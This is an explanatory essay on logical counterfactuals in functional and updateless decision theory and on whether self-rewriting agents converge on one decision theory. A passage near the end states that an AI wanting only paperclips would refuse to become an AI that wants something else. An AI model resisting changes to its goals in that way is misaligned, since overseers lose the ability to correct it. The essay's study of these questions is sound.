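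The rule gives sensible answers in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor bases its prediction only on a gene, many things that influence the agent's choice, such as which argument it thinks of, will be unrelated to the contents of the box, so the choice is not upstream of the contents. If the predictor runs a faithful simulation, anything that influences the agent's output also influences the simulation's output, and therefore the contents. An agent with plenty of suitable evidence could use these patterns to choose between the two graphs.

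The same post describes two exceptions. In the first, influences cancel out. A thermostat turns up the heating when a room is cold, and if it works perfectly, the later temperature is the same however cold the room was. The earlier temperature is therefore related to the heating but not to the later temperature, so the rule would wrongly imply that heating does not warm the room. In the second, A has no measurable causes except those it shares with B. The agent then has nothing to test with and may wrongly conclude that A causes B.

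Logical facts can fall under the second exception in a way that considering more facts can't fix. With the earlier pair of programs that always return opposite answers, anything related to one output is related to the other, so no third fact can determine the direction of the arrow between them. The agent could avoid the problem by treating the two outputs as a single node, but it would need a rule for when to merge nodes.

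In practice, Hebbar would start with an intuitive guess at the graph, compare it with the relationships among the facts, and revise it until the two match. A proper formalisation would eliminate the guess. Until then, agents that start with different guesses could stop at different graphs, each consistent with everything they have checked. Hebbar also thinks independence relationships are the only part of causation that matters. On that view, if two graphs still fit after every possible check, no further fact about logical causation could make one of them right.

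### Where the versions agree and where they part

If all four versions use the same graph, forgetting can change an agent's choice only if the agent has observed something downstream of its output. Cutting can change the choice only if something upstream of the output is related to the outcome by another route. If neither condition holds, all four versions lead to the same choice.

With the usual graphs, this covers the original Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. It also covers a problem that Hebbar uses against CDT, in which someone runs a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances and each run can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two runs press, minus $1 for each press. Under all four versions, the agent compares three presses, worth $997, with none, worth nothing, so it presses. A CDT agent that expects the other runs not to press expects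 its own press only to lose $1, so it doesn't press.

The table sorts the problems, using the graphs described above:

| Problem | Cut only | Cut and forget | Plain conditioning | Forget only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Three runs and a button | Press | Press | Press | Press |
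| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| XOR blackmail by letter | Depends on order of steps | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Logical XOR blackmail | Keep $10 | Keep $10 | Burn $10 | Burn $10 |
| Stranger with a shared influence | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Hebbar does not classify the smoking lesion problem, because the answer may depend on whether an agent knows its own algorithm and which part of that algorithm it identifies with. Hebbar's preferred version agrees with EDT and CDT on logical counterfactual mugging, a bet on an unknown mathematical fact, since none of them recommends paying without a further commitment.

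Commitments can remove some of the differences in the table. A cut-only agent that expects to need a lift can commit to paying the driver before they meet, and then it will act like an agent that forgets. But Hebbar points out that nobody can commit in advance to cooperating with distant strangers, because we are born into that situation. An agent also can't commit in advance if it proves that it will die or burn $10 before the idea of commitments has occurred to it.

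## Is there a correct account still to be found?

Two agents that use different versions of functional decision theory (FDT) can act differently towards the same stranger. Whether either is making a mistake depends on whether there is a correct account of logical counterfactuals. Some people think there is one that nobody has found yet. Others think that several accounts are acceptable and that which one to use depends on the context. The most sceptical think there is no fact about logical counterfactuals beyond how an agent happens to model the world.

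### A technical problem or a deeper one

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They gave the example of mathematicians reasoning about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, meaning that only finitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They added that an FDT agent needs only a narrow class of such judgements, mainly about how a prediction would change if the agent's own algorithm had a different output. People already make these judgements fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

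The mathematicians' case is easier than that of an agent that has worked out its own output, because the mathematicians did not know whether the conjecture was true. People still make sensible judgements about suppositions they know to be false, as the example of P and NP suggests. But agreement about such examples does not show what makes a judgement correct, and people might agree only because they learned from the same textbooks.

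Yudkowsky and Soares are also less committed to a hidden fact than their slogan suggests. They compare the scenarios an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, which help the agent decide but don't describe worlds that exist apart from it. One way of imagining these scenarios can be better than another for some purpose even if no single way is best.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an account of logical dependence modeled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which explains how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has produced one. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they do not know whether Pearl's framework can be extended to solve it. Hebbar is more confident, arguing in *Operationalizing FDT* that the intuition that some logical facts cause others is "pointing to something real", which conditional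 independence can define.

Sceptics doubt that every useful concept has an exact definition. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on this dispute, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for a mindset he doubted, which treats reasoning and intelligence as more like momentum than like biological fitness. Momentum has an exact formula, whereas biologists rely heavily on the idea of fitness but cannot write an equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its traits. Logical dependence might be like fitness. One participant in the online debate about FDT went further and expected that neither logical causality nor ordinary causality has a correct formalisation.

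That seems too strong for ordinary causality. Economists and epidemiologists use Pearl's methods, or similar ones, to calculate the effects of policies and drugs. The methods may need improvement, but so did Newton's theory of gravity, and engineers still got the right answers from it. The success of Pearl's theory is encouraging for logical counterfactuals because causation was once a vague notion too. But researchers can use experiments to correct a wrong arrow in a causal diagram, which isn't possible for logical facts.

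### What philosophers say about impossible suppositions

Philosophers have worked on counterpossibles for decades, mostly without decision theory in mind. They usually start from David Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals, in which "if P were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where P holds. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever Q is.

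Lewis accepted this result, and Timothy Williamson has defended it since. Williamson blames our contrary intuitions on the rule of thumb that anyone who accepts "if P, then Q" should reject "if P, then not Q". The rule works for possible suppositions, and we carry it over to impossible ones. If Lewis and Williamson are right, logical counterfactuals are determinate and every agent could agree about all of them, since all those with impossible "if" parts are true. But no agent could use them to choose, because "if my algorithm defected, my twin would defect" and "if my algorithm defected, my twin would cooperate" would both be true.

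Kocurek describes three families of accounts that avoid this result. One adds impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones and ranks them all by similarity, as Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997. For example, intuitionism is a school of logic that rejects the law of excluded middle (the principle that "P or not P" is always true), so "If intuitionism were correct, excluded middle would hold" sounds false. But if intuitionism is mistaken, it is necessarily mistaken, so Lewis's theory makes the sentence true. With impossible worlds, we can evaluate the sentence at one where intuitionism is correct and excluded middle fails, so the sentence is false.

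The difficulty is then how to rank the worlds. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) tried to imagine the nearest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Since the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he pictured a world radically unlike ours, with no atoms, no electrons and nothing of value. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to picture an ordinary room in which a predictor has filled or emptied a box. The two views give different weight to arithmetic and to everyday facts when judging which world is most similar to ours.

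Nolan also suggested that every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one. Kocurek points out that this conflicts with Counterfactual Robustness, the condition under which an agent stays certain that it runs program A while it imagines a different output. In some possible worlds, the agent runs another program that returns "$1". Under Nolan's ranking, an agent that supposes "my algorithm returned $1" should imagine one of those worlds rather than an impossible world in which A itself returns "$1". The ranking therefore favours the *de dicto* reading of "my algorithm", and anyone who wants the fixed reading needs a different ranking.

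Another family of accounts extends causal graphs with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. An arrow can then mean that one fact holds because of another, a relation philosophers call grounding. To suppose that a theorem is false, we change its node and follow the arrows. This is close to the logical graph of Soares and Fallenstein, and its user also has to decide where the arrows go.

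The third family, which Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak developed in 2021, replaces impossible worlds with changes in what words mean. Someone who says "if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" may just be using the word "planet" differently, without imagining any change in the solar system. Kocurek and Jerzak treat impossible suppositions in the same way. The agent looks for an interpretation of its words and a possible world that together make the "if" part true, and then checks whether the rest is true there too. Kocurek and Jerzak showed that for a simple language of counterfactuals this gives the same logic as impossible worlds, although the two approaches give different logics in richer languages.

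Two agents can share that logic and still disagree about a case. Suppose an agent imagines program A defecting, and does so by letting the name "A" stand for some other program that does defect. If the agent describes its twin as "running A", the twin defects too. If it describes the twin as "running C", where C is a different program that it has proved equivalent to A, the twin still cooperates unless the agent also reinterprets "C". Kocurek accepts that context has to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable, and that in this sense the problem "lingers".

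Schwarz raised a related question. When an agent imagines FDT recommending a different act in one problem, should it hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems? If it doesn't, it may choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he might never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have the child, although he would have no reason to if he could treat his father's decision as settled.

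Kocurek doubts that any one ranking or graph suits every case, and suggests developing different ones for different applications. Artificial agents might learn which ones yield the most utility in typical situations. This would make the problem manageable for engineers, but it would not by itself make agents agree. Two agents facing the same decision problem share a context if the context is just that problem. But if it also includes an agent's purposes and training, they could use different counterfactuals and both be right.

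### Whether impossible suppositions break the probability axioms

An expected-utility calculation needs probabilities, and Schwarz argued that an agent may have no coherent ones when it supposes something impossible. An agent that imagines A returning "$1" presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise it could not calculate anything. But those axioms imply that A returns "$100". In ordinary probability theory, anything that follows from a certainty is itself certain. The agent must therefore be certain either of a contradiction or of the axioms but not what they imply, and the theory allows neither.

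The objection affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preferences and beliefs. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when the agent supposes something.

Kocurek replies that "not" has two senses here. A theorist who writes down the probability axioms uses classical negation, but the agent, inside its supposition, may use a different one. An intuitionist, for example, can give "P or not P" a probability below 1. The theorist can still describe the intuitionist's beliefs with ordinary probabilities by writing classical negation with a separate symbol, as in −P. Then "P or −P" has probability 1, as the axioms require, and "P or not P" is another sentence with its own probability. In the same way, an agent that supposes a contradiction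 can give "P and not P" a probability of 1 while "P and −P" keeps a probability of 0, so the agent's probabilities still satisfy the axioms.

This answers the objection that no probability function could represent such an agent. But the agent must give up some inferences inside the supposition, and the coherence axioms do not determine which. An FDT agent wants to drop "arithmetic implies that A returns $100" and keep "my twin runs A, so my twin returns whatever A returns". Another agent could keep the twin's output as it was and drop the inference from A's output to the twin's.

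### When two devices run the same algorithm

MacAskill thinks FDT is indeterminate because it treats two things as linked if they run the same algorithm, and he denies that there is always a fact about whether they do. This objection has little to do with impossible worlds.

MacAskill's example is a pair of calculators, one ordinary and one from a foreign country. The foreign one is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the minus sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no fact beyond the physical processes that settles which description is right. The same would apply to a predictor that simulates you. On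 one reading of its symbols, it runs your algorithm and you should one-box. On another, it runs a different algorithm and you should two-box.

The calculators themselves pose little problem for FDT. Whatever the minus sign means, anyone who sees one display can work out the other, and an FDT agent seems to need only that. The agent in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* allows for such translations and does not try to define when two algorithms are the same in the abstract.

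But once we allow translations, we have to say how complicated they may be. MacAskill notes that under most theories of computation a physical process runs very many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to match its states to the steps of a program. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined a different output, even though the economy is unrelated to its choice.

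We can reasonably exclude the economy because of how complex the translation would have to be. Reversing a sign takes one simple rule. Reading the agent's choice off the economy would take an enormous table that pairs economic states with outputs. We could fill in that table correctly only if we already knew the outputs, so the information about the choice would come from the table rather than the economy. This test separates the extreme cases, but many translations fall between them in complexity, and there is no obvious place to draw the line.

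MacAskill describes a similar series of cases for predictors. At one end, a physical condition such as a lesion makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in the box. At the other, a sophisticated agent examines the condition, predicts the choice and decides whether to put the money in. FDT recommends two-boxing at the first end and one-boxing at the second, so somewhere in the series a tiny physical change must reverse what FDT recommends. He also doubts that real predictors are usually at the sophisticated end. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box.

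An agent could avoid the sudden jump by letting dependence come in degrees. Let *r* be the weight it gives to the idea that a different output would have meant a different prediction, with the usual 99% accuracy. It gives the remaining weight, 1 − *r*, to the idea that the contents of box B are fixed. One-boxing then beats two-boxing by

$979,000 × *r* − $1,000 × (1 − *r*),

which is positive if *r* is more than about 0.1%. Now take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let *r* be the weight on the idea that the other player's choice would change with the agent's. Cooperating gains 1 if it would and loses 1 if it would not, so the agent cooperates only if *r* is more than 50%. Two agents that assigned weights of 20% and 80% to the same opponent would choose differently, although with those weights both would one-box in Newcomb's problem. Degrees smooth out the jump, but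 the agents still need a rule for setting them.

The researcher Martín Soto found a comparable gap inside a single program. A discussion under the essay *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes the argument from Soto's 2023 draft report on logical updatelessness. To learn how an agent would act if a coin had landed the other way, a predictor can run the agent's program with a false report about the coin, and no contradiction arises. If the predictor instead gives a false report that a digit of pi is even, the agent may calculate the digit and notice that the report is false. To prevent this, the predictor has to alter whatever part of the program calculates the digit, and Soto knows of no principled way to identify that part.

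Someone in the discussion objected that some part of the program is obviously computing the digit, so the difficulty must be practical. This is convincing if the program has a separate routine for digits of pi, but less convincing if that routine also does other arithmetic. Altering it would then change other answers too, and the predictor would have to decide which of them to repair. Soto has come to think that a fixed account of these counterfactuals should not exist even in principle, because they depend on the observer's ontology, the categories the observer uses to describe the world. Demski's subjective theory of counterfactuals is similar but milder, since it keeps some constraints that every rational agent must satisfy.

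### The older stalemate over ordinary counterfactuals

Ordinary counterfactuals, whose "if" parts are possible, have caused a similar dispute. In an example Lewis discussed in 1979, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he asked today, there would have been no quarrel yesterday, and Jack would help him as usual.

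Both lines of reasoning make sense, but they give opposite answers. Lewis concluded that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how to read them. Under what he called the standard resolution, we keep the past as it was until shortly before the imagined event, so Jack refuses. The other reading, called backtracking, changes the past to fit the imagined event, and Lewis thought it needed a special context.

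The philosopher Terry Horgan applied this to Newcomb's problem in the 1980s. On the standard resolution, the contents of box B stay the same whatever the agent does, so the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. On a backtracking resolution, if the agent chose differently, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the agent would get the million by taking only box B. Schwarz, who favours two-boxing, agrees that the backtracking resolution is available when the predictor is highly reliable, but finds the standard one more natural, especially when the predictor is less reliable.

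Horgan at first argued that the backtracking reading of counterfactuals was the right one for Newcomb's problem, because agents who act on it nearly always end up rich. A two-boxer answers that each of those agents would have been $1,000 richer if he had taken both boxes. Each side uses its own reading of counterfactuals to work out what would happen to people who adopted it, then cites the result in that reading's defense. By 1985 Horgan had concluded that the debate was a stalemate.

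Both readings in this stalemate are clear enough to give exact payoffs, yet people still disagree about which one should guide a choice. Something similar could happen with logical counterfactuals. Even if someone worked out how to draw the graph for any problem, making Hebbar's cut-and-forget and forget-only versions fully precise, the two versions would still recommend different acts towards a stranger with a shared influence. We would still have to decide which to follow.

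The post *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* treats this kind of circle as unavoidable. It considers an argument by Stephen Casper, who imagines a designer outside the universe choosing the source code of an agent inside it. The designer uses causal decision theory (CDT) to conclude that the agent should use FDT. But if the argument shows that CDT is mistaken, it is odd to trust a conclusion reached by using CDT. The post answers that we have to start with some framework and can use it to reach a better one. We keep adjusting until our principles and judgements fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This is sensible, but nothing guarantees that everyone will reach the same equilibrium, since Horgan's two-boxer and the one-boxer both already have principles and judgements that fit together.

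### What the failure to agree is evidence for

Wei Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* sets logical counterfactuals beside six other problems that updateless decision theory (UDT) and its relatives have raised:

- UDT has no place for values that refer to oneself, such as wanting to be the one who survives, but people seem to have them.
- Agents may race to commit themselves before others do, even in the order in which they work things out, and the obvious form of logical updatelessness is hard to make work.
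- UDT treats different views about the probability of being one observer or another as different preferences, and it is unclear whether this is right or where the preferences come from.
- If a few CDT agents hide in a population that mostly follows UDT, and random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agents do better.
- Game theory becomes more confusing than it is for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that agents can read their own code, which people cannot.

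Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of these, and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. If it is not, the lack of a correct account of logical counterfactuals might be a sign that agents should not rely on them.

The lack of an agreed account is only weak evidence that no correct one exists, because we would expect plenty of disagreement at this stage either way. UDT dates only from 2009, and few people have worked on the problem. They have no agreed way to check whether a definition of logical counterfactuals is right, as mathematicians can check a proof, and they disagree even about what kind of definition they want. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* compares versions of UDT built on conditional probabilities with versions built on something like causation, and argues that the first kind does clearly better in some problems. Others take Troll Bridge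 to favour the second kind.

Attempts to define logical counterfactuals have so far not converged the way definitions of computability did. In the 1930s, several mathematicians proposed definitions of a computable function that looked very different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions, which persuaded most people that the informal idea had been definite all along. Accounts of logical counterfactuals based on proof search, graphs and logical inductors can lead agents with the same values to act differently.

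Some of those differences should not count, because they come from mistakes such as spurious proofs. The better evidence for indeterminacy comes from cases where nobody can identify a mistake, such as the two programs that always return opposite answers. Exact copies with the same input provide better evidence against indeterminacy, because one logical fact fixes both outputs, and nearly every account that avoids making all counterpossibles true will change them together.

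The evidence so far therefore favours a mixed answer, with more freedom the less alike two programs are.

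## Do agents that rewrite themselves end up with the same decision theory?

Agents might come to make decisions in the same way even if no account of logical counterfactuals is correct. An agent that can edit its own code may judge that a different decision procedure would serve it better and switch to it. If agents with different decision theories all switched to the same procedure, their original theories would hardly matter.

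### How an agent picks its successor

An agent that follows decision theory X chooses a new procedure in the same way that it chooses anything else. It gives each procedure D that it could install a score:

Score of D = Σ P<sub>X</sub>(*o* ∥ the agent installs D) × V(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

Here V(*o*) is the value of outcome *o*, and P<sub>X</sub> is the probability of *o* when the agent supposes, in the way X prescribes, that it installs D. A CDT agent imagines physically installing D, an EDT agent imagines learning that it installs D, and an FDT agent imagines its algorithm returning "install D". The procedure with the highest score is the successor theory, or "son of X". X is reflectively stable if no other procedure scores higher than X.

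The agent can only use its own way of supposing, so the formula leaves "best on reflection" undefined unless we specify which decision theory the agent reflects with.

An agent's choice to keep its own decision theory is also very weak evidence that the theory is good. Arbital gives the example of Alphabetical Decision Theory, under which an agent takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent that follows this theory and has to choose between the alphabetical, causal and logical theories will pick the alphabetical one, so the theory is stable even though it is useless.

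### A rewrite at 7am

In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am. At 9am it will face Newcomb's problem, with the usual payoffs and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The predictor relies on a scan of the agent, which she takes at either 6am or 8am. The 6am scan is as informative as the 8am one, because she can work out from it what the agent will install at 7am.

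If the predictor scans the agent at 8am, the rewrite will affect the prediction, so the agent installs a procedure that one-boxes. If the scan was at 6am, the rewrite comes too late, so the agent installs a procedure that two-boxes. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

An EDT agent conditions on what it installs. Installing a one-boxer is excellent news about box B whenever the scan took place, so its successor one-boxes in both cases. (The EDT agent would have one-boxed without a rewrite too.)

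| | Scan at 8am | Scan at 6am |
|---|---|---|
| Successor of CDT | One-boxes, $990,000 on average | Two-boxes, $11,000 on average |
| Successor of EDT | One-boxes, $990,000 on average | One-boxes, $990,000 on average |

The CDT agent's successor treats copies the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma against a clone, it cooperates if the cloning happened after 7am and defects if it happened before, even though a clone made at 6am will carry out the same rewrite at 7am. Arbital describes the successor as following logical decision theory about correlations formed after 7am and CDT about those formed earlier.

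According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor acts as if it controls only things that are both correlated with its choice and causally downstream of its own creation. An event that merely happens later doesn't qualify, so the successor does not act as if it controls the contents of a box that a predictor fills at 8:30am based on a 6am scan. Nor does it act as if it controls the choice of a twin too far away for any signal to reach.

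Any further agents the successor writes keep the same dividing line, because the successor judges them by what it thinks it controls. Two agents can therefore start with the same decision theory and end up with different ones. Suppose two CDT agents will each face a Newcomb's problem in the evening, based on a predictor's scan at 10am. One can first rewrite itself at 7am, the other only at noon. The first agent's successor one-boxes, the second's two-boxes, and neither successor sees any reason to change.

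EDT's successor has a dividing line too, but it depends on what the agent has observed. Suppose box B is transparent, and the predictor fills it after a 6am scan if she predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. By 7am the EDT agent has seen the million in box B. It now expects $1,001,000 from a successor that takes both boxes and $1,000,000 from one that takes only box B, so it installs the two-boxer. A UDT agent uses its beliefs from before it looked, so it keeps a policy of one-boxing. CDT, EDT and UDT agents therefore end up with three different procedures.

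### Would CDT simply install a logical decision theory?

A CDT agent has good reason to want some kind of rewrite. Before an 8am scan, it would pay $100, or even $100,000, for an assistant to threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. At 9am, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away if it unexpectedly got the chance. Arbital treats this as the kind of reversal economists usually consider irrational.

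Logical decision theory never has this problem, so some people have argued that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to use it. A predictor who scans the agent at 6:59am knows what it will become at 7am. If it becomes an agent that always one-boxes, it will find the box full, so it seems to have no reason to make an exception for scans taken before 7am.

By the agent's own calculation, however, the exception is worth $1,000. The agent knows that the predictor foresaw its decision, but CDT requires it to treat her prediction as unaffected by that decision. An agent that treated the prediction as affected would not be following CDT, and would have one-boxed without any rewrite.

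This answer assumes that the agent can write exceptions. If it could install only plain CDT or plain FDT, it would expect FDT to earn $979,000 more than CDT in each problem with a late scan and $1,000 less in each problem with an early one. It would therefore install FDT unless it expected at least 979 early scans for every late one. An agent might also decide that tracking when each predictor got her information was not worth the effort. Practical limits on what agents can write could therefore lead a CDT agent and an FDT agent to adopt the same theory, even though they would adopt different ones without those limits.

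The successor's decision theory also depends on the situations the agent expects to face. If the agent expected someone to reward followers of Alphabetical Decision Theory heavily enough, it would rewrite itself to follow that theory. The 7am rule holds only where payoffs depend on what the agent does, not on the reasoning behind it.

### A setting that does not correct itself

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, uses the title's term for a property of an AI that self-improvement does not change. Such a property has several possible versions, and an AI with any one of them would want to keep the version it has.

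Utility functions are the standard example of a feature that an agent would not correct by rewriting itself. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and opposes them now. An AI that wants only paperclips would likewise refuse to become an AI that wants something else. But an AI that plays poker badly or misunderstands general relativity has a reason to improve, given its current goals. Yudkowsky counts decision theory among the features that do not correct themselves, because UDT and the theory that a CDT agent would adopt by rewriting itself both seem stable, in different ways. He gives this as one reason why his institute studied decision theory rather than computer vision.

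Decision theories resemble utility functions only partly. Nearly every utility function is stable, so reflection leaves agents with almost as many different goals as they started with. CDT is not stable, and a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors moves much of the way towards UDT as soon as it can. Reflection therefore removes some of the differences between decision theories, but not all of them.

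Gandhi and the paperclip-maker disagree about which outcomes are good, while a CDT agent and a UDT agent that both want money disagree about what would lead to it. The second disagreement seems factual, and better reasoning could settle it, but only if there is a fact about which counterfactuals to use.

Replying to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that such settings would not correct themselves, but pointed out that designers need not get them right in advance. Designers could build an AI that treats its first decision theory as provisional and defers to the views humans would hold on reflection. Several such AIs would converge if they deferred to the same people and those people came to agree.

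### Are decision theories more like values or beliefs?

In an online exchange about why early AI safety researchers prioritized decision theory so highly, one participant argued that decision theories are probably more like values than empirical beliefs, citing the different successors of CDT and EDT as an example.

Another participant found this view extremely unlikely, arguing that greater intelligence surely leads agents to cooperate reliably with their own copies. In fact, a CDT agent will rewrite itself to do so, but only with copies whose acts the rewrite causally affects, as the discussion brought out. The defender of convergence accepted that it would be incomplete, and compared decision theories to Bayesian priors, the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence. The defender argued that priors converge only within classes, yet nobody concludes from this that beliefs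 are like values. The defender also suggested that every mind that gets built might fall within one class of decision theories, but was not confident of this.

As an example of convergence within classes, three agents watch 1,000 tosses of a coin, 700 of which land heads. The first agent began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and the second began by giving the first toss a 90% chance of heads. Both now give the next toss about a 70% chance of heads. The third began certain that the coin was fair, so it still gives heads a 50% chance and will continue to do so however many more tosses it sees.

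The first two agents converge because they agree on how probable each toss would be under each bias, so the same tosses move both towards the same answer. It is hard to find evidence that would bring agents with different decision theories together in this way. For example, watching one-boxers get rich will not persuade a CDT agent to change its theory, because it already expected them to get rich.

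Arbital proposes one check against the facts. An agent's prediction about the act it actually takes can be compared with what happens. Suppose two thirds of people one-box, the predictor is never wrong, and an undecided CDT agent puts the chance that box B is full at two thirds. The agent expects about $668,000 from taking both boxes, but gets $1,000 when it does.

A CDT agent can correct its prediction by noticing which way it is leaning and revising its beliefs before it acts. In Newcomb's problem, it then expects $1,000 from taking both boxes and nothing from taking one, so its prediction is right, but it still two-boxes. This remedy works less well in Death in Damascus, where a man who leans towards either city concludes that Death is waiting there and starts leaning towards the other. Letting him randomise stops the loop, but Arbital notes that his prediction is then wrong again. The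 check therefore counts against some versions of CDT, but it can't distinguish between theories that agree about the acts their followers take and differ only about the acts they don't take.

Decision theories therefore converge in the same pattern as priors, but through a different mechanism. They converge when agents make commitments about the future, and evidence that one theory is correct contributes little.

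### Which procedures preserve themselves?

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove that agents using some procedures would choose to keep them. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so that it persists like a pattern of tiles repeated across a floor.

Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. The proof is short:

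1. Take any policy that includes a rewrite, such as a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron.
2. There is another policy that looks the same from outside but involves no rewrite. The robot only pretends to solder, and afterwards acts as the altered robot would have acted.
3. Assume that the world is fair, in the sense that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. (Punishing an agent for walking east is fair on this definition. Punishing it for being written in C++ is not.)
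4. The two policies then have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers the one with the rewrite.

Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because a single calculation fixes everything the agent will ever do, so it has no later self to trust. They turn to UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, which calculates the best response to each observation separately.

This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. It always knows whether it is making the first or the second choice. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time, red is the better choice now, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would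 want to switch to UDT 1.1.

If no such traps arise, UDT 1.0 also preserves itself. A further theorem covers an agent that knows its later choices will follow UDT 1.0 but not what they will be. This theorem needs stronger assumptions. Each rewrite may change the response to only one observation, and the agent must know how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the strength of your next chess move before you have found it. They present all these results as sketches and have not extended them to agents that are uncertain about the outputs of computations.

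The theorems show that UDT can be stable, but they don't show that it is the only stable endpoint. The short proof relies on two facts: the agent picks the policy with the highest score, and policies that behave alike get equal scores. Demski and colleagues compute the scores from ordinary conditional probabilities, but the argument would also work with another account of counterfactuals, as long as it gave equal scores to policies that behave alike. So it seems that agents with rival accounts could each pass the test, and each would keep its own account.

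Two UDT agents with different priors can also keep making different choices after evidence has brought their beliefs together. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. A UDT agent whose prior for heads is one half pays, because a policy of paying costs $5 on average and earns $50. A UDT agent whose prior for heads is above 10/11 refuses, even though both agents now know that the coin landed heads.

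In a variant by Demski and colleagues, the coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after these particular tosses, a UDT agent takes them into account. If she instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, a UDT agent goes by its original estimate of the coin's bias.

Suppose one UDT agent has a prior that makes heads 50% likely and another has a prior that makes it 99% likely. They watch the same thousand practice tosses, about half of them heads, and both come to expect heads roughly half the time. In the averaging version, the first agent still pays. The second still refuses, because on its prior a policy of paying costs $9.90 on average and earns $1. After this much shared evidence, the difference in priors would no longer matter for ordinary Bayesian agents, but these two still act on their original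 priors.

### Two accounts of logical counterfactuals at 7am

The same test can be applied to agents that differ only in their logical counterfactuals. What follows is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

Suppose two FDT agents have the same beliefs and values. One uses the cut-and-forget version of the logical do-operator, and the other uses the forget-only version, which leaves in place the arrows into the agent's output. Each can rewrite itself at 7am and will then face a stranger in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

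Suppose the stranger will read the successor's code at 8am and make the same choice as the successor 90% of the time. Both agents expect 1.8 from installing a cooperator and 1.2 from installing a defector, so both install the cooperator, as a CDT agent would. The rewrite physically affects the stranger's choice, and neither operator removes that connection.

The rewrite also makes the agent's question easier. Before it, the agent had to ask what would follow if a fixed program returned something it does not return. Now it can ask what the stranger would do after reading a different program. That is an ordinary question about how a device responds to a different input, and the agent could answer it by experiment.

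Now suppose that the stranger decided before 7am, and that his choice is correlated with the agent's only because both weighed the same argument for cooperation. If his choice is also correlated with what the agent installs, the two agents disagree about the rewrite just as they would about the choice itself. The forget-only agent installs a cooperator, and the cut-and-forget agent installs a defector. Each successor then approves of itself, so later rewrites will not bring them into agreement.

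Disagreement about the direction of an arrow should follow the same pattern. Two cut-and-forget agents could draw the arrow between their own output and a predictor's model in opposite directions, and so choose differently in Newcomb's problem. An 8am scan settles the direction, because the code each agent installs physically determines what the scanner finds. With a 6am scan, the agents may still disagree about the direction, and one can install a one-boxer and the other a two-boxer.

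Agents with rival accounts would therefore tend to make the same commitments about anything that depends on the rewrite, but they could still disagree about the situations they were "born into". Even to agree that far, they need accurate beliefs about options they haven't tried. Garrabrant's agent with the rich trader never learns that taking 10 is better, and it could be just as wrong about a procedure it has never installed.

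Such mistakes may be hard to undo. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that a process of self-correction stops when its product no longer wants to change, whether or not that product is good. An early error can therefore lead the process to a stable state that it never leaves. For example, someone trying to balance respect for human cultures against individual freedom may find it simpler to drop one of them, and is then unlikely to take it up again.

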